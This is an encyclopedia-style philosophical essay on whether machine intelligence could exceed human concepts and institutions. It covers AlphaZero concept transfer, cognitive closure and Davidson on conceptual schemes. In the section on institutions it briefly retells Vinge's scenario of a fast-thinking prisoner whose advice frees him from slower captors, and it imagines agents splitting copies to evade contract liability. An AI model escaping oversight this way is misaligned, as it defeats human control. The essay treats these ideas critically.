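# Whether intelligence could exceed human concepts and institutions, and why the idea is often dismissed

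## What it would mean to exceed human concepts and institutions

The claim that intelligence could exceed human concepts and institutions means that a non-human mind, or a society of such minds, might reason with ideas that people cannot grasp, or organise itself in ways that governments, firms and courts cannot contain. The claim can be weaker or stronger depending on its wording. A weak version could be met by an existing chess program that wins by moves a grandmaster can later explain. A much stronger version would require a machine whose reasons no person could ever state, whatever help they had. Nobody has yet shown that such a machine exists, and philosophers disagree about whether it could.

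The chess program is AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind trained only on games it played against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked inside the program for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters. They searched its internal activity for patterns that were stronger in the lines of play it chose than in those it rejected. They kept only the patterns that another AI program could learn from examples and that carried information missing from human games. In one position, a grandmaster developed his bishop to the natural square at once. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further to provoke a pawn move, then brought it back. After seeing the continuation, the grandmaster could explain that this was better because the provoked pawn gave White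 something to attack.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives the scores. Each player solved a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's answers to them, and then solved new positions built on the same ideas. The share of answers that matched AlphaZero's rose from 0 to 42 per cent for one player, from 33 to 58 and from 25 to 42 for two others, and from 38 to 44 for the last. The totals imply only twelve or sixteen positions per score, so the last player's gain is one position, and the new positions may have been easier. One idea, about valuing space over material, did not get across at all. A grandmaster found the right move in a position before the lesson and missed the right move in another after it. Any idea that no other program could learn would also have been filtered out before a grandmaster saw it, so the finding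 that AlphaZero's knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp" applies only to ideas that another program could learn.

### Concepts, schemes, institutions and superintelligence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls concepts the building blocks of thoughts. Philosophers disagree about what they are. Some identify the concept CAT with a mental representation, something like a word in the head. Others identify it with an ability to tell cats from other things and draw conclusions about them. A third group takes it to be an abstract object, the meaning that the word "cat" expresses. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke holds this third kind of view, partly because it allows for concepts that humans may never acquire, given their intellectual limits. Those who think concepts are mental representations reply that there may also be types of representation that never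 occur in a human mind. And if concepts are abilities, there may be abilities to sort and infer that no human has. So all three views allow for concepts beyond human reach.

Experimenters need a definition of a concept that they can test. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts*, researchers who study animals often ask whether an animal's responses generalise across a whole category, or whether it can learn an abstract relation such as same and different. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and test for it by teaching it to another agent, who should then do better at some task. This works well for chess, but an idea that no other agent could learn would fail the test.

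A conceptual scheme is the system of concepts through which a mind or a culture sorts its experience. Schemes differ even among people. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) gives the example of Russian, which requires its speakers to distinguish lighter blue (*goluboy*) from darker blue (*siniy*), while English uses one word for both. It also mentions an essay by Jorge Luis Borges in which an invented encyclopedia sorts animals into categories that look arbitrary to any outsider. Both examples show that a different scheme can still be accessible. An English speaker, for instance, can see both blues and learn the two words in a minute.

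Sociologists use "institution" for lasting social forms such as governments, families, universities, companies and legal systems. Jonathan Turner defines an institution as a complex of positions, roles, norms and values that organises relatively stable patterns of human activity, a definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* treats as typical. According to *Extitutional theory*, Max Weber defined institutions more briefly as the rules of the game.

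A superintelligence, finally, is a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in virtually all areas of thought. A machine could meet that definition without any ideas people cannot understand, by doing what clever people do, only much better and in every field. Pierucci and colleagues claim that a language model may use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. That claim concerns how the model is organised inside, not how intelligent it is, so even a quite ordinary system might contain such distinctions.

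### Four senses of exceeding

"Exceeding human concepts" can mean at least four things:

1. Doing better at tasks people understand. A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster than anyone alive, and every schoolchild knows what it is doing.
2. Finding ideas people can follow once told. Two people fail to get a sofa through a door until a neighbour suggests standing it on end. Neither would have thought of it, and both see at once why it works.
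3. Using ideas too long or intricate for a person to hold. In a national railway timetable, a planner can check any single connection, but nobody can keep all the trains in mind together and see why one of them has to leave at 8.14.
4. Using ideas no human can represent at all. A dog can learn that a suitcase means someone is leaving. No amount of training will give it the idea of a non-refundable fare.

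The example for the fourth sense has to come from an animal, because a human could represent any idea that a writer could offer as an example. This weakens the case for the fourth sense. The analogy makes the possibility vivid, but it doesn't show that anything is beyond human understanding in the way that airline tickets are beyond a dog's.

One way to tell the senses apart is to ask what would help. A person outdone by a calculator needs only the answer. Someone who missed the trick with the sofa needs an explanation. The railway planner needs paper, time, good notation and colleagues to share the work, and may make a lot of progress with enough of them. Understanding an idea in the fourth sense would take a different mind, even with all of this help. The third and fourth senses are the hardest to tell apart in practice, since a person who fails to understand something after ten years cannot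 easily know whether an eleventh would have been enough.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made a related distinction in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He called a mind like ours but faster "weak superhumanity" and contrasted it with "strong superhumanity", which would involve more than speed. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence was about weak superhumanity.

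Public arguments often begin with one sense and end with another, as Vinge's essay does. His evidence that superhuman machines were coming was the steady improvement of computer hardware, which bears on speed and so mainly on the first sense. Yet he concluded that science-fiction writers faced an opaque wall across the future, with the unknowable behind it. That conclusion needs a further argument that more speed eventually produces a different kind of thought, and the example of the dog counts against that. An analogy can lead to the same shift. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), in an email discussion of whether people could understand posthuman minds, began from the attractive analogy that a posthuman would be to a human as a human is to an insect. Anyone who accepts this analogy has accepted the fourth sense before considering any evidence.

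A more recent case is Move 37, which AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, played in a 2016 game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. The move startled both Lee and the commentators. Schut and colleagues present it as a prominent example of knowledge unique to machines. It was unique when AlphaGo played it, but people have discussed the move ever since, so it belongs under the second sense, like the sofa example.

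Doubters overgeneralize too, usually in the other direction. They point out that grandmasters could follow AlphaZero's ideas and infer that no machine will ever have ideas beyond human understanding. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* gives them some support. It reports that researchers found many familiar human chess concepts inside the program, although it had never seen a human game. But the researchers found them by looking for concepts they already had. Chess is also a narrow domain with fixed rules, where a good idea leads to a visibly better position on the board.

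### Exceeding institutions

Something similar holds for organisations. If a group of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, did a company's monthly accounts overnight, it would be doing a human organisation's work faster. A manager could still identify which agent kept the books, which reviewed them and which signed them off. A group might also coordinate in ways that people cannot. Firms have departments and reporting lines partly because no employee could read every message that ten thousand colleagues send, so agents that could read them all might not need departments. Or the group might act in ways for which law and management have no categories. For example, an agent might sign a contract and then split into two copies, one of which keeps the contract while the other breaks it, before the two merge again. A court would have no clear way to decide which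 party was in breach, and an employer would have no clear way to decide which agent to dismiss.

Turner's definition suggests a rough test of whether outsiders can still describe what the group does in terms of positions, roles and norms. If they cannot, the existing categories have failed, though perhaps only for a while. Lawmakers have invented categories before, such as the limited company, a legal person with no body. An arrangement that puzzles today's courts may also seem obvious once somebody finds the right description.

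Speed matters more for institutions than for concepts. Being faster is the least mysterious way for a mind to exceed ours, but an inspector who needs six months to examine a group that reorganises itself every week can't keep up, even if each arrangement is easy to understand. Vinge imagined a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly than he does. Over years of his own time, Vinge argued, the prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice for them that would also set him free. This assumes that the captors let him keep thinking while they deliberate. If they could switch him off during that time, they would be in a much better position.

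Some people think institutions have already passed this point. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the Microsoft economist Glen Weyl told a Harvard audience that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. The announcement of his talk, the Berkman Klein Center's *How to be the Superintelligence You’ve Been Waiting For*, lists religions, corporations, markets and democracies as examples. In the third sense this is plausible, because no employee of a large manufacturer knows how to make everything it sells. But the people in these institutions do understand the parts between them, so we can infer little from them about an organisation whose members are not human.

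### From Turing to 2026

The idea is older than present AI systems. Turing (1950), in the paper that proposed judging a machine's thinking by its conversation, hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, and expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. In Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* (1961), generations of scientists catalogue the shapes formed by a sentient ocean that covers a planet, but never learn what it is thinking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. He argued that it could design even better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. Vinge presented the idea at a NASA symposium in 1993 as the Singularity. The word came from John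 von Neumann, but in the recollection Vinge quotes, von Neumann spoke only of accelerating technology, and Vinge thought he meant ordinary progress. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject from specialists to politicians and technology executives. Good and Bostrom defined their machines by performance, which is the first sense, while Lem imagined the fourth. By the autumn of 2026 the subject was publicly controversial, and Pierucci and colleagues cited the OpenAI researcher Jakub Pachocki describing advanced AI as an "alien mind".

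### Three questions

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether an intelligence could exceed human concepts or institutions, whether this is happening, and whether the people who say it is are credible. The first depends on arguments about minds, such as those of Colin McGinn and Thomas Nagel on whether there are truths humans cannot grasp. The second depends on particular cases, such as the 2026 machine-written proof about the Riemann zeta function, and on which of the four senses each case falls under. The third depends on people's track records and incentives, and on whether anyone independent has checked their claims.

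Good's forecast shows why predictions of when machines will surpass human intelligence should be judged separately from arguments that they could. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against Good's ability to predict dates, and a little against people who forecast as he did. It doesn't refute his argument that a machine good enough at designing machines could improve on itself. Vinge, who admitted that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

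In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities in Cork, argued that the people predicting superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it, that the promised date keeps slipping, and that talk of distant catastrophe brings companies money and authority while drawing attention from present harms. He called this "politics masked as predictions". If he is right about all of this, we have good reason to discount what those people say, but that doesn't settle whether a machine could have ideas beyond us, or whether one now does. A company's credibility still matters when only it can examine its own unreleased system, because outsiders then have to decide how far to trust what it tells them.

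Turing saw no harm in conjecture as long as the writer made clear which statements were proved and which were guesses. Hype and alarmism both fail that test. Hype consists of claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence and serve to raise expectations, money or attention, while alarmism consists of warnings that go beyond the evidence. One statement can be both, as when a company advertises its product's power by overstating its danger. Doubt can also go beyond the evidence, as it did among the people Turing described who rejected thinking machines because the consequences would be too dreadful.

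All these words describe how well a claim fit the evidence available when someone made it, not whether it later came true. A forecaster who gave a one-in-three chance of flooding was not alarmist just because the river didn't flood. A promoter who made a claim without grounds is still at fault if it happens to come true.

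## Whether some thoughts are closed to the human mind

The usual argument that some ideas are beyond human minds starts with other animals. No amount of training will teach a dog what a prime number is. Human brains evolved too, and evolution is very unlikely to have produced one that could understand everything. So there are probably truths that no human will ever grasp, though a different kind of mind might find them easy.

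Philosophers call this condition cognitive closure. McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if it cannot grasp it with the ways it has of forming concepts. Closure varies from one kind of mind to another. Monkeys presumably cannot form the idea of an electron, even though electrons are real and physics students can understand them.

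Closure is much stronger than ignorance. Nobody will ever know what Cleopatra ate on her tenth birthday, but anyone could understand the answer. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) set out three further conditions for closure. The obstacle must lie in the thinker, so regions of the universe too distant to observe from Earth don't count. It must hold in principle, however much time and money people spend. And it must be complete, so that no human could ever come up with a true theory of the subject.

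### The argument from animals

In steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Dogs, rats and monkeys cannot grasp some truths that humans can grasp.
2. Human brains, like theirs, are evolved organs with a fixed build.
3. So there are probably some truths that humans cannot grasp.

Hardly anyone disputes that dogs cannot grasp the concept of a prime number. We can check this because we have the concept ourselves and can look for signs of it in a dog's behaviour.

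The comparison between brains is less secure. Demircioğlu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, defends the argument but points out that an analogy depends on relevant similarities. Two books may both have green covers without being equally worth reading. Being evolved does seem relevant, since it helps explain why dogs never acquired the concept of prime numbers, which would not have helped them catch rabbits. But what a brain evolved to do is a poor guide to what it can understand. Prime numbers didn't help our ancestors catch rabbits either, yet humans came to understand them. Similarly, the philosopher Maarten Boudry writes in The Next Web's *Why philosophers believe we've reached peak human intelligence* (2019) that human brains did not evolve to discover their own origins, yet they managed it.

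The claim that humans are probably closed to some thoughts also needs defending. The argument for it is that every other species we know of is closed to something, and it would be odd if humans were the only exception. But no other species has writing, algebra or universities. If those affect which thoughts a species can have, what is true of other species may not be true of humans. Demircioğlu concludes only that human closure is a hypothesis worth taking seriously. He compares it with the philosopher Thomas Reid's suggestion that other planets might have life because they, like Earth, have sunlight and moons. Nobody has found life there so far, but the suggestion was reasonable.

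### Arguments from the build of the mind

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of psychology, argued in 1983 that there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". Vlerick (2014) reconstructs his argument in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*. Fodor reasoned that anything that learns must have some structure of its own, because things without any, such as bricks, don't learn. He could not see how a mind could have built-in structure without that structure ruling out some beliefs. He also held that every basic concept is innate and that people form new concepts only by combining the basic ones. He added that we have no guarantee that the concepts needed for true science are among those we can build.

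The linguist Noam Chomsky reached a similar conclusion from his theory of language. Children hear too little speech to work out a grammar from scratch, so Chomsky thinks they are born with a plan of what human grammars are like. The plan that lets them learn English or Japanese would prevent them from learning some alien language. He believes that humans also have an inborn capacity for science, with its own scope and limits. Chomsky calls a question a problem if people could in principle answer it, and a mystery if they could not. The mechanism of heredity was a problem in this sense even before Crick and Watson worked out the structure of DNA. But he doesn't think anyone can sharply separate mysteries from unsolved problems.

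The comparison with language leaves open whether we could reach some thoughts by methods that don't come naturally to us. A team of linguists might work out an alien grammar that no child could pick up at home, if they treated it as a puzzle and spent thirty years on it. Likewise, if an inborn plan limits human science, slow and unnatural methods might get around those limits.

Vlerick's own objection is to inferring limits on what we can think about from limits on how we think. He imagines two creatures that locate points in space. One uses a pair of coordinates, and the other divides space into frames, then divides the right frame into smaller frames, until it reaches the point. The second creature may be unable to understand coordinates, but it can locate the same point just as precisely. Similarly, a bat and a frog can find the same fly, the bat by echo and the frog by sight. So even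 if humans can't use some ways of representing the world, it doesn't follow that there is any part of the world they can't think about.

This is enough to refute Fodor's claim that a structured mind must miss something important. Vlerick grants that some things may still be closed to humans, and his example depends on a creature that can keep dividing frames indefinitely. If it had to stop after three divisions, it could not tell many points apart. People who think humans can understand anything need to show that human thought has no such limit.

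### Animals that cannot ask

Daniel Dennett had a simpler objection to the animal analogy, which Boudry heard him make in a public debate. A dog will never find out whether there is a largest prime number, but it will never wonder about it either. People do wonder, and they improve their questions over time. To suggest that humans face questions they can never answer, the analogy would need an animal that understands a question but can never reach its answer, and Dennett thought there was no such animal.

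*Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument* (Bevandić, 2017) describes Uriah Kriegel's argument about meaning, which holds that nobody fully understands a problem without some conception of what would solve it. Rats, for example, know no trigonometry and aren't troubled by trigonometric problems. Someone who understands the question "What is John's weight?" knows that "150 pounds" would be an answer and "yes" would not, even without knowing John's weight. If Kriegel is right, a problem that people can state properly cannot have a solution that is closed to them.

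Kriegel's example is unusually favourable to him, because every possible answer about John's weight has the same simple form. "Why did the bridge collapse?" is a harder case for him. A six-year-old can ask it and knows that "yes" would be the wrong kind of answer, but has no conception of metal fatigue. Kriegel could reply that the child only half understands the question. But adults may only half understand their own questions about consciousness, and McGinn could accept that. Demircioğlu notes that it takes very little to ask about something. Anyone who says "What is that property that physicists call space-time?" has asked a question about space-time.

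Dennett also based an argument on how much language can express. He imagined a library that contains every possible book. One book must contain the best solution to the problem of free will that anyone could write in under five hundred pages of short English sentences. If we can understand every sentence in it, Dennett asked, couldn't we understand the book?

The best account of consciousness in short English sentences may still be a poor one, just as the best description of a symphony in semaphore would be. A reader can also understand every sentence of an explanation without understanding the explanation. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, describes a child who knows the rules of chess and sees a player resign when the opponent could force checkmate in four moves. Both players explain how and demonstrate it on the board, but the child can't follow, and tests suggest that the child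 never will. The explanation uses only ideas that the child already has, such as king and move. Presumably there are too many possible replies for the child to keep in mind at once.

Demircioğlu's main answer to Dennett and Kriegel is that some closure has nothing to do with questions. He separates linguistic closure, in which a creature misses a truth because it can't understand the question, from non-linguistic closure, in which understanding the question is irrelevant. Suppose a rat has to turn left at the prime-numbered junctions of a maze (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on) to reach food. It doesn't need to ask anything to do this, but it still can't do it. If animals can fail in this way without any question being involved, our ability to ask questions doesn't protect us from failing in a similar way.

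Dennett's side could answer that language gives humans numbers, so it would also overcome the rat's difficulty with primes. That seems right for prime numbers. It is much less clear that language would overcome every such failure, and Kriegel himself concedes, in a passage Demircioğlu quotes, that an evolved mind can hardly be immune to all forms of principled ignorance.

Even if Dennett and Kriegel were right about every question people can ask, there might be questions people can't ask. *Transhumanism and Philosophy* (Torres, 2014) distinguishes being able to ask a question but not answer it from being unable even to ask it. A dog cannot ask about quarks, and it does not know that it is ignorant of them. A human in the same position would feel no puzzlement and would have nothing to report. *Conceptual Limitations, Puzzlement, and Epistemic Dilemmas* (Deigan, 2023) points out that nobody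 can believe, disbelieve or doubt what they cannot grasp.

Boudry thinks that this gives very little support to mysterians, the philosophers who hold that some problems will always defeat us. He argues that we can say nothing about questions we can't frame, so it is arrogant to presume that some of them will never be framed, even if it sounds modest. He is right that we can't describe such questions in detail. But people often know that things of a certain kind exist without being able to give an example. A librarian can be sure from borrowing records that the library holds books nobody now alive has read, without being able to say what is in them. Mysterians would also need some evidence for their claim.

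### People with a permanent mental age of nine

Thomas Nagel's version of the analogy compares people with other people, which avoids the trouble about language. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he considered people who have a permanent mental age of nine. They can talk, ask questions and learn a great deal, but will never understand some things that other adults understand. Nagel then imagined beings whose minds are as far above ours as ours are above those of people with a mental age of nine. Such beings might understand things that we never could.

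Nagel also imagined a world in which the nine-year-olds are the only people. One of them, whom he calls Realist junior, wonders whether there are things that he and everyone like him could never understand. His friends tell him that this makes no sense, because he can't say what such a thing would be. We know he is right, because general relativity would be true in his world even if nobody there could learn it. Yet his friends would find their objection as convincing as adults do when they make it to each other.

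Edward is not persuaded by Nagel's case against the view that whatever exists must be something we could possibly conceive. He thinks Nagel has only explained why most people find this view hard to believe. The philosophers who hold it know that it sounds strange, but they have reasons for it, such as Donald Davidson's argument from translation, and Edward says Nagel has to show what is wrong with those reasons. He adds that it would be equally unsatisfying to answer someone who denies free will by explaining why people naturally believe in free will.

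This is a fair complaint about how much Nagel proved, but unlike the dog, the nine-year-olds in his example have language and can pose questions, and some answers are still out of their reach. It is less clear whether they lack certain concepts altogether or, like Edward's chess-watching child, have all the concepts but can't keep track of them.

### Consciousness as a test case

Unlike most defenders of closure, McGinn names something he thinks is closed to us. He believes that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces consciousness, and that humans will never grasp this property. He argues that through introspection we are aware of our own experiences, such as pains and colours, but not of how they depend on the brain. When we study the brain, we observe objects in space. As Bevandić reports the next step, a theory we devise to explain physical observations will need only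 physical concepts, so it won't lead us to consciousness either. McGinn concludes that we have no other way to discover the property.

McGinn argues that a mind could understand a problem and still be closed to its solution. David Hume thought that all human ideas are copies of sensations. McGinn thinks Hume was wrong about humans, but asks us to imagine a creature whose mind does work that way. It could watch iron rust and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of an atom, because nobody has ever had a sensation of one. It would be puzzled forever by things that chemistry students can explain. Because the creature is imaginary, it can't show how likely it is that our own minds are closed to some solutions, but it does make the idea seem coherent.

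Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of confusing representational closure, which is being unable to state the right answer at all, with psychological closure, which is being able to state it but not to grasp it intuitively. McGinn wants to establish that no human could produce the true theory of consciousness. But according to Vlerick and Boudry, his evidence is that the problem is "numbingly difficult" to make sense of and that the head spins when we think about it. This is evidence about how people feel when they consider a theory, and people can have a true theory that makes their heads spin. In quantum mechanics, for example, a particle can be in two places at once. The physicist Richard Feynman said he could safely claim that nobody understands the theory, but physicists use it every day to make extremely accurate predictions.

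The accusation fits much of McGinn's 1993 book, from which Vlerick and Boudry take most of their quotations. It fits his 1989 article less well, because the argument there about introspection and observation concerns which concepts people can form, regardless of how they feel about them. That argument has a different weakness, which is that McGinn has to assume he already knows every way people will ever form concepts. Vlerick mentions Kant, who held that people can only conceive of space and time as absolute and independent of each other. More than a century later, Einstein conceived of them otherwise. McGinn mentions Locke, who thought the true science of matter would always be beyond us and now seems to have been wrong.

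These examples are weaker evidence against the mysterians than they seem. A mistaken claim that a question is closed to humans is eventually refuted when someone answers the question, but no event confirms a correct claim. The history of science can therefore contain plenty of refuted claims of closure and no confirmed ones, whether or not humans are closed to anything.

Being able to state a theory has to mean more than reciting it. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which Boudry uses as an example, a computer works out that the answer to the ultimate question of life is 42, and nobody knows what to do with it. Vlerick and Boudry would not count this as access to the truth. They require a connected set of ideas, such as physicists have for quantum mechanics, that fits the facts and would have been wrong if the facts had been different.

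### Whether humans can understand anything

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), by contrast, the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. He accepts that other minds might be faster or have more memory, but says people can make up for both with computers. In his view, the idea that we could never explain some part of nature is little better than an appeal to the supernatural.

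It is unfair to compare McGinn's mysteries with the supernatural. In *Mysterianism Revisited*, he insists that they are mysteries of nature and that what a mind can understand depends on its endowment. A dog can't understand its owner's tax return, even though the return isn't supernatural.

Deutsch has better support in the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules, and he modelled it on a person calculating with pencil and paper. The Church–Turing thesis holds that such a machine can carry out any calculation a person could do by following definite rules. Turing also showed that a single machine can imitate any other, given a description of it. A person with enough paper can do this too. So if all thinking is computation, a person could in principle carry out, step by step, anything that any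 other mind does.

DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, concluded that once a mind is universal, no higher level of mind is possible. On this view, the ideas that nobody can fully grasp are too large for human working memory, and people can get around that limit with a pen or a laptop. People who replied pointed out that no brain is strictly a universal computer, because some programs are too big for it. They also noted that an ant's brain might count as universal in the loose sense, yet nobody expects ants to learn chemistry. The obvious response is that ants lack the right program for learning. But then the Church–Turing thesis no longer supports DragonGod's conclusion, because it concerns which calculations are possible, not which creatures can learn what.

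Another commenter asked at what IQ a person becomes a universal learner. If the answer is 90, there must be some explanation of what changes between 89 and 90. If there is no sharp line and people are universal to different degrees, then a machine might be more universal than the cleverest human. A further reply compared languages with ways of writing numbers. A notation could be universal in the sense that it can express any whole number, as our numerals can, and still have no way of writing a half.

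Boudry and Vlerick rely less on the theory of computation and more on what people have done with tools. McGinn once illustrated our natural limits by remarking that humans can't fly, and Vlerick replies that they do, in aeroplanes. A ten-year-old with pencil and paper can do sums that most adults couldn't do in their heads. Instruments turn X-rays into pictures, and scientists build on the work of thousands of others. Boudry imagines alien anthropologists who visit Earth forty thousand years ago and report that this ape will never learn about bacteria or curved space. Our brains have hardly changed since then, yet we have learned about both. Boudry, Vlerick and the physicist Taner Edis made the same case at greater length in *The End of Science?* (2020).

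They conclude that anyone who declares a problem closed to the human mind has to show why no possible combination of tools and colleagues would help. No mysterian has shown this, and it is hard to see how one could. But the aliens' mistake doesn't prove that tools have no limit. Boudry suggests that if there is a limit, progress may slow gradually as each advance takes more effort than the last, rather than stop suddenly.

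Tools also differ in how much of the work they leave to the person. Vlerick mentions a colour-blind man who learns to call things red when his wife does. He can then pick out every red object in the room, but only because she can see which ones are red. A telescope lets an astronomer see further, but she still has to work out what she has seen. If a computer does that for her too, she may depend on it as the colour-blind man depends on his wife.

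### A trillion steps by hand

Suppose a machine reaches a conclusion after a trillion elementary operations, each as simple as adding two digits or copying a symbol. A laptop can do that many in a few minutes. The Church–Turing thesis implies that a person could do them too, but at one operation a second, without sleep, the work would take about 31,700 years.

A million people could do it in under twelve days if the work could be divided among them. Often it can't be, because one step needs the result of the step before. People would also make mistakes. Even one mistake in every million operations, which would be a good rate for a tired human, would leave a million mistakes in the calculation.

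Even if they get it right, they may have no idea what the calculation was about. Each of them has added digits and copied symbols, and can confirm that every step followed the rules. But if someone asked how the result would change with a different starting point, they would have to do the whole calculation again. The philosopher John Searle made a related point in 1980. He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by looking up rules for manipulating the characters. Searle used the story to argue that computers don't understand anything. Some of his critics replied that the man and the rulebook together might understand Chinese, but they accepted that the man himself does not.

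A long calculation can still be understood, however. Someone who adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 in order will do nearly a million additions and get 500,000,500,000 without seeing why. But the numbers can be paired from the two ends, 1 with 1,000,000, 2 with 999,999 and so on. There are 500,000 pairs, and each adds up to 1,000,001, so the total is 500,000 × 1,000,001. Anyone who sees this understands the sum better than the person who did all the additions, and can work out the sum to two million in a few seconds.

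Much therefore depends on whether a machine's trillion steps have a short explanation of this kind. Some calculations can't have one, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long results, and so most long results have no short description. This doesn't show that any of those results are interesting, and a superintelligence would want shortcuts as much as we do. But its shortcuts might be much longer than ours. A mind that could hold a million items at once might be satisfied with an explanation in a million parts, which would help us no more than the original calculation. People who try to follow very long machine proofs already have a version of this difficulty.

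Deutsch could fairly reply that he distinguishes carrying out a computation from understanding it. He claims that people can create explanations without limit. But the Church–Turing thesis does not support that further claim. It guarantees only that people could carry out the steps of another mind's computation, not that they could understand them.

### Limits we could not notice

The physicist David Wolpert doubts that language and mathematics deserve the confidence that people like Deutsch place in them. In *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?* (2022), he points out that all the mathematics humans have written down consists of finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet, as do human writing and speech. It may be a lucky coincidence that reality can be described in the format that suits our brains, or we may notice only the parts of reality that can be described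 that way.

If Wolpert's suspicion is right, Turing's machine is universal only among things that think in finite strings, because it works with them too. Finite strings can still prove facts about infinite sets. Euclid, for example, proved in a few lines that there are infinitely many primes, though nobody could ever list them all. Wolpert has no example of something that finite strings leave out, and he could hardly give one, since he would have to write it down. It seems reasonable to treat his suspicion as an open question, which is how he presents it.

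### How far each argument reaches

The example of the dog and the prime numbers illustrates the fourth sense of exceeding, in which a mind cannot represent an idea at all. If the analogy carried over to humans, it would establish that some ideas exceed us in this sense, but it is weakest on language and tools. Fodor, Chomsky and Wolpert also argue for the fourth sense, but they show at most that it is possible. McGinn argues for it in the case of one particular truth, but doesn't rule out new ways of forming concepts. Nagel's example of nine-year-olds withstands the objection about language, but it may illustrate only the third sense, in which an idea is too long or intricate to hold in mind. Edward's example of a child watching chess certainly illustrates only the third sense.

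Quantum mechanics is closer to the second sense, which covers ideas that people can follow once told. Physicists can state it, use it and correct each other's mistakes, though it never quite stops feeling strange.

Dennett and Kriegel argue against the fourth sense, but only for questions that people can ask. Their arguments don't cover the child at the chessboard. Pencils, computers and colleagues help with the third sense, though nobody knows how far. If thinking is computation, the Church–Turing thesis implies that people could reproduce any other mind's steps. This doesn't rule out the fourth sense, because a person can carry out steps without having the ideas behind them. It doesn't rule out the third either, as the trillion-step calculation shows. The third sense is by far the easiest to defend, because it requires only an explanation with more parts than a person can keep in mind,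 not a hidden property of the brain or the existence of superior beings.

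## Whether a way of thinking could be impossible to translate

The arguments for closed thoughts work only if we can make sense of a mind whose concepts we could never share. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that we can't. He was attacking the view that people in different cultures or periods may see the world through concepts so different that nobody could translate between them. If he was right, the claim that an alien or a machine thinks in a wholly untranslatable way has no clear meaning.

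### Davidson's argument

Davidson begins by linking conceptual schemes to languages. Two people can share a scheme even if one speaks Japanese and the other English, as long as each can translate what the other says. People with wholly different schemes would therefore speak languages that can't be translated into each other.

Suppose explorers on a distant planet find creatures that hum at one another, and after thirty years of study nobody has translated a single hum. The hums may express thoughts beyond our grasp, or they may not be a language at all. Davidson thinks any evidence that nobody can interpret the hums is also evidence that they aren't speech. But he thinks this needs an argument, because simply asserting it would make being translatable into a familiar language part of the definition of a language.

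His argument starts from the observation that a woman who says a bridge is unsafe presents herself as believing it, and intends others to take her that way. To treat the hums as statements, we would have to credit the creatures with equally specific beliefs and intentions. We might guess from the way a creature runs that it is frightened, but to tell that it thinks the engineer lied about the steel, or holds any belief that specific, we would need to understand some of what it says.

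Understanding what others say requires agreeing with them about a good deal. Davidson imagines a friend who says "Look at that handsome yawl" as a ketch, a similar kind of boat, sails past. If the friend has good eyes and a clear view, he probably uses "yawl" for the boats we call ketches. We conclude this by assuming that he sees roughly what we see. Without that assumption, his word could mean anything, even "teapot", since he might believe that a teapot is sailing by. Davidson calls this policy charity, and he thinks we have no alternative to it. If we want to understand other people, "we must count them right in most matters". We can still disagree with them, but only against a background of shared beliefs.

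So we have a reason to call the hums a language only if we can interpret some of them, and we can interpret them only if we find that the creatures agree with us about most things. But creatures who agree with us about most things don't have a wholly alien scheme, so we could never have a reason to say we had found one.

People who believe in alien schemes might look for a test of language that doesn't mention translation. They might suggest that the hums are a language if they organise the world, or if they fit it. Davidson answers the first suggestion by pointing out that someone can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but would be baffled if asked to organise the closet and leave its contents alone. Organising the world also means sorting the things in it, and if a language sorts the same things as ours, we can begin to translate it. On the second suggestion, Davidson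 argues that a theory that fits all possible evidence is just a true theory. An alien scheme would then be one that is largely true but untranslatable.

To rule this out, Davidson turns to the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that a theory of truth for a language should give a statement for each of its sentences. One such statement is that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half translates the German. Davidson concludes that we have no concept of truth in a language apart from translation.

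This step is less convincing than the rest. We can't write such statements for the hums, but perhaps the creatures could write them in their own language, and we seem to understand the suggestion that they could. A Finn who will never learn Chinese understands that some Chinese sentences are true. Davidson could fairly reply that other people can translate Chinese into Finnish, but this brings us back to whether we could have any reason to call the hums a language, and Tarski doesn't help with that.

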